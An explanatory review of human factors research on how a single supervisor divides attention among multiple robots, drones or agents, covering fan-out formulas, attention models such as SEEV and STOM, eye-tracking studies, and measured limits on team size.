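# How human supervisors of many agents divide their attention, and whether automated suggestions help

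## The supervisor's job and how it is measured

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for machines that do most of the work on their own, and steps in when one needs help. One supervisor may look after several agents, which can be search robots, drones, driverless vehicles or AI programs. The agents all work at the same time, but the supervisor can think through a hard problem with only one at a time. Most of the research comes from robotics and military aviation, where running a single vehicle used to take several people and engineers wanted one person to run several vehicles. The same problem has since arisen in software, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats overseeing many AI agents as a matter of allocating scarce human attention.

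In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, the US military's research agency asked teams to send robots into tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves to map them and find objects such as backpacks and phones. The challenge is a good case because its rules let only one person per team communicate with the robots once they had entered the course. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes that person's work for Team CoSTAR, a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory entry that usually fielded four to six ground robots.

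Suppose the supervisor is searching the map for passages that no robot has reached. One robot falls over, and its status indicator flashes red. Another has sent an image of what may be a backpack. The supervisor has to check the image because the recognition software makes mistakes and the team can make only a limited number of submissions. In CoSTAR's older interface, a check took about 90 seconds. If the supervisor checks the image first, the fallen robot stays down for that time and nobody looks at the map. CoSTAR redesigned the screen to cut the check to 15 seconds, which helps a lot, but the supervisor still has to choose what to do first.

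### Watching the whole and dealing with the parts

The supervisor must track the overall state of the system and also deal with single agents. Kaufmann and colleagues call these tasks "macromanagement" and "micromanagement", terms borrowed from strategy games, whose players switch constantly between the map and one unit in trouble. Their interface had one-click shortcuts for jumping to a robot and zooming back out.

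The winning team gave each demand its own window. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), one window showed the shared map, each robot's last known position and what each robot was doing. In the other, the supervisor selected one robot, looked through its cameras and gave it commands. Only the selected robot could send live images, which saved bandwidth and kept the supervisor on one robot at a time. The team had learned from the first two events, in which the supervisor had to handle several computers and made a significant fraction of all mistakes. Better autonomy on each robot does not remove the problem if the team then fields more robots. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), from another team in the challenge, reports that the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew in size and complexity.

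Both demands call for situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, separate awareness of one robot from awareness of the whole team. The distinction matters because a supervisor who is focused on one robot's camera feed may know exactly why that robot is stuck but not know that two others have stopped.

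### Interaction, neglect, switching and waiting

Researchers describe the job mostly in terms of time. Interaction time is how long the supervisor spends on one agent before it can work alone again. It includes getting oriented, deciding what to do and giving the command. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) found that giving the command was a minor part of the interaction in their work with several robots. Most of the interaction is the supervisor's thinking, which makes it hard to measure.

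Switching time is the time the supervisor takes to decide which agent to attend to next. Some studies, including *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), count it as part of interaction time, so interaction times from different papers are not always comparable.

Neglect time is how long an agent works acceptably without the supervisor's attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe an agent's effectiveness as falling the longer it goes without attention. Neglect time ends when effectiveness drops below a minimum set by the designer. A longer neglect time is not always better. A slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so the supervisor can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done.

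Neglect time also depends on the person. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by putting a robot at a random spot with a random goal and timing how long it kept making progress. The results were consistently too high because real users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot early, or did not trust it and gave it shorter tasks.

Waiting time is the time an agent spends idle or degraded before it gets the attention it needs. The fallen robot in the cave waits 90 seconds if the supervisor attends to the image first.

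### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents that one supervisor can handle effectively. The basic formula, which Olsen and Goodrich set out for identical robots, is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 15 seconds, the formula gives 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots. The supervisor serves the first robot for 15 seconds, then the other four for 15 seconds each, and returns to the first after 75 seconds, just as its 60 seconds of independent work run out. The "+ 1" is the robot the supervisor is serving. Counting it makes sense if it keeps working during the interaction, as a car does while someone steers it. If it stands still until the supervisor has finished, only four robots are productive at any time.

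The timetable is perfect, and real supervisors are not. Robots run into trouble at irregular moments, two at once, and sometimes nobody sees it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting in the same example, fan-out falls to 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. The supervisor can handle three robots instead of five, even though the robots and the controls are no worse.

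The correction is rough. It counts a robot's waiting time as work for the supervisor, even though the robot is waiting because the supervisor is busy with another one. Waiting also grows with the number of agents, so a wait measured with four drones may not hold for eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not a forecast. That caution seems right, because when Crandall and Cummings compared the predictions of four methods with the team size that worked best in a simulation, none was consistently accurate.

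### Where the waiting comes from

Cummings and Mitchell identify three kinds of waiting. An agent waits during an interaction while the supervisor works out what is wrong and what to do, in a queue while the supervisor is busy with another agent, and whenever the supervisor has not noticed that it needs something. Interaction time already includes the first kind, so the formula's waiting term includes only the other two to avoid counting the first twice.

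They measured all three with twelve participants, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with few changes of plan and one with many.

| Source of the wait | When the experimenters counted it | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction | From the participant's selection of a drone in trouble until a solution reached it | 81.5 s |
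| The queue | Several drones needed attention, and the participant went straight from one to the next | 35.0 s |
| Failure to notice | A drone needed attention while the participant was doing nothing else | 263.7 s |

Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. The exact seconds deserve little weight because the simulation ran several times faster than real time, the spread was nearly as large as the mean or larger, and the experimenters had to infer what people had noticed from mouse clicks and time stamps. A participant who was busy with one drone and also unaware of another does not clearly belong in any one row. Still, the wide gap between 35 and 264 seconds suggests that these supervisors lost more time to problems they had not seen than to those they had seen but could not get to.

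An attention aid can directly shorten the time a problem waits unnoticed by making the problem noticeable. It can also shorten switching time if it makes the choice easier.

The queue is harder, because an aid that only directs attention does not reduce the work in it. What it can change is the order. Suppose two robots need help at the same moment, one for 90 seconds and one for 15. The supervisor has 105 seconds of work either way, but whoever comes second waits 90 seconds in one order and 15 in the other. Serving the quick problem first is the policy known as shortest job first. It is one example of an allocation policy, a rule for which agent gets attention in each state of the system, and there are several methods for computing better ones. (If the robot with the longer problem is about to drive off a ledge, the short job can wait.)

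Shortening the interaction wait mostly requires better controls or a more capable agent. An attention aid can help only at the start of the interaction, by giving the supervisor the context along with the prompt. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that the time supervisors spent reorienting themselves added to the wait, but could not separate it from the rest of the interaction.

### Four kinds of aid

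In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) argue that time-critical systems need technology that helps the supervisor attend to the right task at the right time. Such aids differ in how much of the choice they leave to the supervisor.

An alarm signals that an agent needs attention but does not rank it against the others. Examples are the red flash on CoSTAR's screen and the sound CERBERUS's supervisor heard whenever a robot reported a new object.

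A display arranges information so that the supervisor can see where attention is needed. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes an interface whose map shows each robot's goal and planned path, so the supervisor can judge where a robot is heading. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one group saw the drones' schedule as a table and another saw the same information as coloured timelines.

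A recommendation also suggests what to attend to next, though the supervisor may ignore it. People easily confuse it with an alarm. Crandall and Cummings (2008) distinguish the two in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. In their earlier simulations of search vehicles, visual alerts marked the vehicles that needed something, but participants had no guidance on which to serve first. They set their own priorities, which varied from person to person.

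With an imposed order, the system chooses which agent comes next, and the supervisor handles it.

Real products mix these with plain automation, which takes the task away from the supervisor. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes how CoSTAR's assistant, Copilot, planned and scheduled tasks and also carried out those that were not critical to safety. With Copilot and the new interface, the team's best run sent six robots into the course in 5 minutes 31 seconds; at an earlier event, each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes. The gain is large, but the screen, the planner and the amount of automation had all changed, so nobody can tell how much of it came from better-directed attention. Finding out requires experiments that change one thing at a time, and most of those use simulations.

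### What the studies measure

The most obvious outcome to measure is a mission score. In Crandall and Cummings's simulation, participants had robots fetch objects from a maze, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out. Any such score depends on a judgement about what each gain and loss is worth. Collecting three more objects and losing one more robot raises this score, but would lower it if a robot counted as much as ten objects.

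Detection time is the delay between the start of a problem and the supervisor's response to it, and missed events are problems the supervisor never responds to. These measures need to be interpreted together because average detection time excludes missed events.

Workload is how hard the job is on the person. Experimenters estimate it from performance on a secondary task, such as answering chat messages, or from bodily signs such as heart rate and eye activity. They can also ask participants directly, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After the task, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the six in pairs and choose which contributed more to the workload.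 These choices set the weights for an overall score from 0 to 100. Many studies skip the weighting and take the plain average. Both scores rely on participants' judgement after the fact, and both can miss changes that offset each other, such as a fall in time pressure and a rise in frustration.

A common way to measure situation awareness is to freeze the simulation and ask participants what is going on, which interrupts the work under study. In 2007, Crandall and Cummings still called objective, non-intrusive measurement an open question. Workload and situation awareness also dominate earlier research on small groups of remote pilots sharing a larger number of aircraft, according to NASA's *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*.

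An aid can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another, partly because the attention it draws to one place is taken from another. People also use the time an aid saves to do more work. When CoSTAR cut the image check from 90 seconds to 15, it lowered the threshold for reporting a possible object so that the supervisor could check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. This may well find more objects, but it does not reduce the supervisor's workload.

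In Cummings and Mitchell's study, one version of the aid highlighted periods when several drones would need the participant at once and recommended schedule changes. Its users had shorter interaction waits than people with only the table or the timelines. But they fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones, and in the busier session their queue waits were as long as those of people with the bare table. Only three people used each version, so the result points to a possible problem but doesn't show how common it is.

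## How supervisors divide their attention

Some of Cummings and Mitchell's participants lost track of their drones because they were busy improving the schedule. They clearly should have checked the drones more often, but how often is harder to say. The best-known early answer comes from John Senders, who studied people monitoring several instrument dials at once. In 1964 he proposed that an observer needs to look at a dial as often as its reading changes.

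### How often to look

Senders borrowed a result from communication engineering. Suppose a reading wavers, and the fastest part of the movement completes W cycles per second. W is the signal's bandwidth. Someone who samples the reading 2W times per second has enough information to reconstruct the whole signal, so:

looks per second = 2 × W

share of time spent on the dial = 2 × W × length of one look

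If a drone's altitude varies at up to 0.1 cycles per second, the supervisor needs to check the altimeter 0.2 times per second, or once every five seconds. At half a second per check, this takes 10% of the supervisor's time. A battery gauge that varies at up to 0.005 cycles per second needs one check every 100 seconds, which takes another 0.5%. Monitoring nine such drones would take 94.5% of the supervisor's time even if nothing went wrong, leaving too little time for a tenth drone.

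Senders also expected observers to look longer when they need a more precise reading. His practised observers looked more often at the faster dials, roughly as the formula predicts, but they checked slow dials more often than they needed to and fast dials less often than they needed to. One likely reason for the extra checks is that people forget what a dial showed. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) studied the subject for NASA in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*.

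The formula fits robot supervision only loosely. It assumes that the observer wants to follow every movement of every dial and that all dials matter equally. A supervisor doesn't need to follow every wobble in a drone's altitude, only to be warned before it gets too low. Also, a robot waving its arm over an empty table produces a lot of change, while one that has fallen over produces almost none.

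### Adding value, salience and effort

The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed largely for aviation, keeps Senders's idea and adds the missing considerations. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly something stands out, and effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to it. Expectancy is how likely the observer is to find new information there, which is where Senders's bandwidth comes in. Value is the importance of the task multiplied by how relevant the information is to it. One version of the equation is:

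attraction = salience × expectancy × value − effort

A simulation based on SEEV picks an area to look at about three times per second, with probability proportional to each area's attraction (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015, *Discrete task switching in overload*).

In an example with invented scores, a supervisor has two things to look at. A busy robot's camera feed has salience 2, expectancy 3, value 1 and effort 1, which gives it an attraction of 5. A status light on another screen has salience 1, expectancy 1, value 5 and effort 2, which gives it an attraction of 3. The supervisor directs five of every eight looks to the camera feed, although the light matters more. If the light starts flashing and its salience rises to 3, its attraction rises to 13 and it gets about 72% of the looks.

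Other versions of the model add the factors instead of multiplying them. Addition seems better suited to predicting distraction, because it allows a flashing but irrelevant object to draw looks, whereas multiplying by a value of zero predicts none. Only expectancy, value and the unavoidable effort of looking matter for deciding where someone *should* look. Wickens and colleagues report that experts' scanning comes closer to this ideal than that of less skilled people.

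Engineers also use SEEV to test designs without human participants. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe its use in NASA software that simulates how an operator's attention moves around a workplace.

Rare problems are easy to miss, both in these models and in practice. A supervisor who doesn't expect an agent to fail seldom checks it, so a failure can go unnoticed for a long time. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended SEEV to predict when pilots would miss unexpected events outside the centre of their vision, and compared it with data from 25 studies. Low expectancy may also help to explain why unnoticed problems caused so much of the waiting in the four-drone experiment. Cummings and Mitchell found that even in a highly automated system, where the supervisor only handles exceptions, such waits reduced the estimated number of vehicles per person by 36% compared with a formula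 that ignores waiting.

### Staying with the current task

A supervisor can glance at a robot in a fraction of a second without committing to anything, but controlling it directly may take a minute or more. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria proposed the Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM) model for choices about longer tasks like this. It applies when someone has too much to do and cannot do two things at once. At each step, the person either continues the current task or switches to a waiting one. Waiting tasks are more attractive if they are easy, interesting, important or salient.

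Wickens and colleagues combined results from 31 experiments to measure how strong these tendencies are. The clearest finding was that people tend to stay with what they are doing. Across 25 estimates, they stayed about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 58 to 62%). Many of these experiments asked participants to do two short tasks equally often and in random order, so someone with no preference would have stayed half the time. Eleven experiments compared an easier task with a harder one, and people chose the easier one 63% of the time.

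The 60% figure is good evidence of a bias towards staying, but using it as a rate for robot supervisors would be a mistake. Most of the choices behind it took place within a second or so. Wickens and colleagues suggest an interval of 0.7 seconds for each step of the model. If a supervisor chose that often and stayed 60% of the time, the chance of remaining on one task for ten seconds would be below one in a thousand. Real supervisors spend much longer than that on a stuck robot. Features of the job, such as how difficult it is and how much they have to remember, must be part of what keeps them there.

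There is less evidence on the other influences. In one workplace study that Wickens and colleagues cite, tasks with a visible reminder had a 28% advantage over tasks without one. Priority had surprisingly weak effects. In an earlier flight-simulator study, it affected how long pilots stayed on a task once they had started, but not necessarily whether they started it. Telling supervisors which agents matter most may therefore not be enough to direct their attention to those agents.

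In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested STOM on more realistic tasks. More than fifty students divided their time between a simulated spacecraft's life-support system and a robotic arm with an imaginary astronaut attached. They either steered the arm by hand or supervised an autopilot that moved it. The life-support system developed a fault in each trial. A decision aid helped to diagnose the fault in the first six trials but was unexpectedly missing in the seventh. The experimenters used head movements to estimate where people were looking.

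People looked at the life-support system more during faults and when the arm was on autopilot. During the fault, the autopilot group looked at life support 73% of the time with the aid and 83% without it. People also kept their attention on harder tasks for longer, whereas in the earlier experiments they preferred easy tasks. These findings are compatible, because people may prefer to start easy tasks but find hard ones more difficult to leave halfway, when they would lose their train of thought.

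After seeing the data, the experimenters changed the model so that difficulty made a task more attractive. The revised model accounted for 96% of the variation in attention across eight conditions. It describes these results well, but the fit is weak evidence that it would predict new ones, because there were only eight data points and the experimenters chose the direction of difficulty's effect to match them. Priority again had little effect, but participants had been told that the two tasks were equally important, which limited the effect it could have.

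### What eye trackers reveal about supervisors

Mouse clicks show when a supervisor acts, but not whether a supervisor who did nothing had seen the problem. Eye trackers help show whether they had. In *Single Operator, Multiple Robots*, Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010) used eye movements to model perception, the first level of a supervisor's situation awareness. They treated visual scanning and attention allocation as the processes that produce this awareness.

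Later work from the same laboratory converted the time measures behind fan-out into measures that an eye tracker can record. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) built a model that predicts supervisors' failures as they work. When a drone is heading for a dangerous area, the model uses how long the supervisor took to look at the drone or the things around it, how many times the supervisor looked at irrelevant objects, and how much time remains before contact. Frequent looks at other objects correspond to a queue, because the supervisor is busy elsewhere.

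*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) used such measurements to sort failures by cause. Students supervised five simulated drones on a map with 18 hazardous areas, one of which moved every four seconds. They had to steer the drones around the hazards and, whenever a drone reached a target, search a photograph for an object such as a ship or a car. During a search, the drones kept moving but the students could not give commands on the map, so attending to one drone left the other four without help.

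The experimenters distinguished three ways a participant could fail to protect a drone: never looking at it, looking too late, or looking in time but then turning to something else and not returning. A record of clicks would show nothing in any of these cases, but they need different remedies. A brighter signal could help someone who never looked, while someone who looked and then forgot needs a reminder or fewer things to remember.

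Participants often looked at a threatened drone but dealt with something else first. In one group of the second experiment, which had 45 usable participants across all groups, a hazard flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed it, about 41 seconds before possible contact. Participants in this group postponed in this way an average of 12 times. Most of these postponements did no harm, and once participants had looked at a threatened drone, they dealt with the danger about 94% of the time. Postponing is often sensible with 41 seconds to spare, but supervisors risk forgetting to come back.

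### Which robots attract a look

SEEV does not specify what counts as salient or valuable on a screen showing many robots. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tried to find out by recording people's gaze and then asking them to explain it. Their tool, Attune, is meant for use before a team of robots is deployed, so that designers can see what draws a particular supervisor's attention.

Twelve people who had never used Attune watched recordings of two robots at once for eight minutes. Each robot had three camera views, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper. Four participants watched kitchen work, four living-room activities and four a search for a missing person in a hallway. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 60 times per second. Afterwards, Attune selected and replayed some of their gaze shifts from the last five minutes, and participants explained why they had switched from one view to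 the other.

The analysis concentrated on shifts from one robot to the other. Zhou and colleagues gave each kind of robot behaviour an attraction score:

attraction score = share of gaze shifts towards the behaviour / share of time it took up

If a robot spent 10% of the session grasping objects but grasping drew 20% of the attention shifts, grasping would score 2. A score of 1 means people looked as often as chance would suggest. Precise hand movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below.

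The low score of idle robots is worrying for supervisors, since an idle robot may be stuck. One participant reported being bored when a robot got stuck and becoming interested again when it seemed to find something new. But the participants were watching recordings and didn't have to rescue stuck robots. A supervisor responsible for keeping the robots moving might look at an idle one much more.

Participants explained some shifts of attention as deliberate checks. One said, "I just wanted to check how Robot 2 was doing." Others said they had reacted to something that appeared on the screen. When asked to rank what had drawn their attention, six of the twelve put the robot's behaviour first, four chose visual features and two chose the task. Several said they watched less actively when they could not tell what a robot was trying to do. A designer might therefore hold a supervisor's attention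 by making the robot's purpose clearer, without adding another signal.

These explanations are only partly reliable, because people can invent a plausible reason after seeing what happened next. One participant worried that the replay "makes me fake remember". Participants also had to talk to the robots throughout the session, which may have changed where they looked.

### How much supervisors differ

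People using the same screen layout looked at different things. In the Attune study, some focused on a few of the six camera views and others spread their attention more widely. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely participants agreed on which robot actions were most attractive, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.24 across all twelve participants, but between 0.54 and 0.70 among people watching the same kind of scene. Agreement about the robots' movements was lower, at 0.14 overall, and could have arisen by chance.

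The study cannot establish that the scene matters more than the person, because every participant saw a different combination of recordings. Differences between people are therefore mixed up with differences in what the robots did. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues would need to show several people the same set of recordings.

A single ratio of time spent on the overview to time spent on individual agents would not mean much either, because it depends partly on the interface. Gartenberg's participants had to give up control of the map whenever they searched a photograph, and the robot-arm participants shifted about a tenth of their looking time from one task to the other when a decision aid disappeared. Time spent getting oriented also fits neither category neatly. In some experiments, people who controlled vehicles remotely spent an average of 30% of each run doing nothing but trying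 to understand the situation.

The same supervisor may also divide attention differently from one hour to the next. Devlin et al. note that workload changes often for people who supervise several drones, and that a busy period can affect performance after it ends. Experiments that last eight or ten minutes could easily miss such effects.

### Staying too long and leaving too soon

Wickens and colleagues use the term "cognitive tunneling" for staying with one problem and failing to switch to others. The crew of an L-1011 airliner, for example, became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear failure that they stopped monitoring their altitude, and the aircraft crashed into the Everglades. A robot supervisor makes the same error by continuing to work on freeing one robot without noticing that others have stopped. The experiment in *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots*, which used 24 search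 robots, included a notification for supervisors who spent too much time on one robot.

The bias towards staying makes this error likely, especially when the job is difficult. Supervisors can also find it hard to notice that they are making the error, because success feels close enough to make each extra ten seconds on a stuck robot seem worthwhile, and the delay affects other robots that they aren't looking at.

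Leaving too soon also wastes time, because the supervisor has to work out the situation again on each return. Suppose two stuck robots each need 60 seconds of work, plus 10 seconds of orientation on every visit. A supervisor who finishes one before starting the other gets the first moving after 70 seconds and the second after 140. A supervisor who alternates between them, doing 20 seconds of work per visit, needs six visits of 30 seconds each, so the first robot moves after 150 seconds and the second after 180.

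Resuming an interrupted task at the wrong point can be worse than resuming it slowly. *Applied Attention Theory* describes how pilots preparing for take-off in Detroit in 1987 turned to a request from air traffic control, then resumed their preparations past the point where they should have set the flaps. The aircraft crashed and more than 100 people died. Gartenberg's participants made a milder version of this mistake when they saw a threatened drone, turned to another job and failed to return in time.

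Whether a supervisor should stay with one robot depends on how long it takes to get oriented after a switch and how fast things get worse elsewhere. Finishing one job first makes more sense when the other robots stop and wait for help than when they are drones that keep flying towards hazards. A quick glance at the overview is often a good compromise because the supervisor can keep the current job in mind. Two seconds of checking after every 20 seconds of work takes about 9% of the time, much less than switching fully to another robot and back.

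### How good is unaided scheduling?

A supervisor who notices every problem still has to decide the order in which to handle them. Sheridan and Tulga (1978), in *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*, studied this choice with aircraft piloting in mind. Tulga and Sheridan (1980), in *Dynamic Decisions and Work Load in Multitask Supervisory Control*, describe a version of the problem in which tasks appeared at random on a computer screen, lasted for different periods and offered different rewards. Participants could work on only one task at a time.

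Tulga and Sheridan compared participants' choices with a model built around an optimising algorithm. Because nobody can know which tasks will appear next, the model also had to estimate future demands. It included two human limits, which are that people take time to respond and give less weight to later rewards than to immediate ones. A participant who ignores a large but distant reward does worse than a perfect scheduler, but may be right to ignore it if new tasks are likely to disrupt any long plan.

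*Strategic Behavior, Workload, and Performance in Task Scheduling* (Moray et al., 1991) reports three experiments in which participants had several tasks to finish within a fixed time and could choose the order. Knowing the correct scheduling rule had only a weak effect on how well they scheduled, and time pressure mattered much more. Training supervisors in scheduling theory therefore looks unpromising on its own, at least where they have to apply it in a hurry.

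Finding the best order can take a lot of work, because five waiting agents can be helped in 120 possible orders and eight in 40,320. No supervisor checks them all, and in simple cases a rule such as taking the shortest job first is enough. Suppose three stopped robots need 10, 30 and 90 seconds of help. Their combined wait before help begins is 50 seconds if the supervisor takes the shortest job first, 130 seconds on average in a random order, and 210 seconds in the worst order.

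The order matters here, and so does the time spent choosing it. All three robots wait while the supervisor thinks, so 20 seconds of planning adds 60 seconds of combined waiting and reduces the gain over a random order to only 20 seconds. If the jobs took 40, 43 and 47 seconds instead, the best order would save just 7 seconds of combined waiting compared with a random one, and planning for more than about two seconds would add more waiting than it saved.

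This gives some support to the common habit of doing easy tasks first. When easy tasks are also quick, the habit comes close to shortest job first and takes almost no planning. It fails when the supervisor misjudges how long a job will take, or when the slow job is urgent. If the 90-second job involves a drone with 100 seconds of battery left, a supervisor who does the two quick jobs first will start it 40 seconds later and lose the drone.

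## How the division of attention changes team performance

A supervisor who helps the wrong drone first may lose one drone. A whole mission involves dozens of such choices, and their combined effect can't be calculated by adding up the separate losses, because each choice changes what the supervisor faces next. Experimenters can measure the combined effect by varying the number of agents and comparing the scores. Crandall and colleagues did this with RESCU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles), the simulation in which robots fetch objects from a maze.

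### Why eight robots did worse than six

A RESCU mission lasts eight minutes. The supervisor sends simulated robots into an unmapped building to collect up to 22 tokens. The supervisor clicks a button to select a robot and drags a marker to set its destination. The robot finds its own way there, though the supervisor can redraw its route. Before the robot can pick up a token, the supervisor has to find a named city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for studying camera images. The robot then carries the token to one of two exits. A yellow message marks any robot that has no task, needs help with a token, or is in danger of being left behind in the last minute.

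Sixteen people each supervised teams of two, four, six and eight robots, in varying order, after training and three practice sessions. They collected the most tokens with about six robots, but lost more robots as team size increased. The score (tokens collected minus robots lost) was therefore highest with four to six robots and lower with eight. The average participant could not manage more than six robots, though some could.

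To find out why, Crandall and colleagues counted what participants did in each minute. The six-robot and eight-robot missions looked similar except at the start and the end. With eight robots, the average participant sent more than six into the building in the first minute. In the sixth and seventh minutes, participants were still sending in robots that no longer had time to reach a token and get out with it. They then spent much of the last minute calling back robots that had no tokens. Participants also sent in more robots than could collect tokens when they had two, but they usually got them out, whereas with eight they ran out of time and lost more of them. The yellow warning in the last minute came too late to prevent this because participants had already made the mistake of sending the robots in.

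The score dropped because participants used the extra robots, which they didn't have to do. Leaving a robot outside carried no penalty, so someone with eight robots could have used six and expected about the same score as with a six-robot team. Only three people used fewer robots than they had. The others may have assumed they were supposed to use all eight, and they had no table of average scores showing that fewer would be better.

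### What a switch costs

Every time the supervisor changes from one robot to another, some time goes on getting ready to help. Say the supervisor is rerouting robot A when robot B reaches a token. The switch has four steps:

1. Choose B over any other robots that are waiting.
2. Recall or work out B's situation, including where it is and what it was doing.
3. Decide what B needs and give the command.
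4. Return to A, remember the plan for it and check what has changed.

Only the third step helps B directly. Crandall and Cummings count the first step as switching time and the second and third as interaction time. They don't name the return to A separately, and it would mostly appear as a longer second step on the next visit.

In the earlier fan-out example, each robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, so one supervisor can handle five robots. If the supervisor also spends five seconds per visit choosing a robot and recalling its situation, the number drops to four.

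The second RESCU experiment gives a measure of the recall step. Each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer when the computer chose the next robot than when participants chose for themselves. Crandall and colleagues attribute the extra time to participants working out the situation of a robot they had not picked. This makes sense, because people who choose a robot have usually just looked at what it is doing. Automating the choice therefore saves some time in selecting a robot but adds some to recall. Over 40 interactions, the added time would total 64 seconds, or 13% of the eight-minute mission.

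Supervisors also need to notice that a switch is necessary. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving two-digit sums, which took up the attention that other robots would need in a real team. Participants either steered the robot by hand or placed waypoints for it to follow. The robot sometimes got stuck. Without a signal, people using waypoints took significantly longer to notice and deal with a stopped robot than people steering by hand, probably because a more independent robot lets its supervisor become absorbed in something else. A beep and a flashing icon removed this difference. The average delays were at most about three seconds, but participants had only one robot to come back to.

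Switching to a different kind of work seems to hurt performance more than switching to a different vehicle. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested this with experienced operators of military ground robots, who patrolled a simulated border fence at 7 km/h. The operators had to spot obstacles in the vehicle's path and hazards on the fence.

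| Arrangement | Time to spot an obstacle | Obstacles missed | Time to spot a fence hazard | Fence hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person drives, another watches | 4 s | 3% | 3 s | 2% |
| One person drives and watches | 7 s | 6% | 9 s | 5% |
| One person only watches, for five vehicles | 5 s | 4% | 4.5 s | 3% |

Watching five vehicles made people only slightly slower than watching one, while driving and watching the same vehicle made them much slower. Porat and colleagues attribute this larger slowdown to switching between the two jobs. Switching probably contributes, but a person doing both jobs also has more to do, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Only three people took part in each of the one-person arrangements.

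The time needed to return to an interrupted job is harder to quantify, because none of these experiments measured it separately and modellers have to assume a value. In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) ran a computer simulation, without human participants, that added a time penalty whenever the supervisor moved to a different type of vehicle or task. Moving between two identical drones with the same task added no penalty. This accounts for the mental adjustment to a different kind of work but leaves out much of what a returning supervisor has to remember, since two identical drones can have quite different problems.

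### How many agents one person can handle

In the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell survey, the maximum number of vehicles one person could supervise ranged from one to twelve for aircraft and from one to eight for ground vehicles. Operators in one experiment by Porat and colleagues supervised 15 drones, while operators with similar backgrounds in the same laboratory supervised no more than three in other experiments. The figures differ mainly because the supervisors had different tasks.

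In a study by Porat and colleagues, five experienced military operators only had to check the health of drones, looking for faults in readings from systems such as the engine and the communications link. They began with five drones and a paper checklist, and could see one drone's readings at a time. Checking a drone took five minutes, and none of them could imagine adding a sixth drone. The researchers then put all the drones on the screen together and marked abnormal readings. This cut the checking time to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, even with ten drones. With a later version, which showed a single status icon for each drone on the map, they could handle 15 to 17 drones.

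The next improvement reduced that number. Graphs of how each reading had changed over time helped the operators find the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But they now managed only ten drones, because they spent more attention on diagnosis. Judged by team size alone, the graphs made things worse, although the operators understood the faults much better. (The same five people tried each version in turn, at least a month apart, so practice may account for some of the gains.)

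The limit was much lower when operators had to use the drones for a mission. Ten operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Three operators completed the task with some success, and the other seven gave up. They had trouble following three unrelated camera feeds, even though each four-minute scenario contained only eight events and no two happened at once. In later experiments, single operators had extra tools, including one that moved a drone automatically between chosen points, but three drones remained the limit.

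| Agents and job | Limit or best team size |
|---|---|
| RESCU robots: assign goals, reroute, search a map | 4 to 6 |
| Drones: notice health faults (Porat and colleagues) | 15 to 17 |
| Drones: notice health faults and find their source (Porat and colleagues) | 10 |
| Drones: direct the cameras and run the mission (Porat and colleagues) | 3 |
| Unmanned vehicles: approve the system's proposals (earlier studies) | 4 to 5 |
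| Unmanned vehicles: step in only to stop the system's actions (earlier studies) | 8 to 12 |

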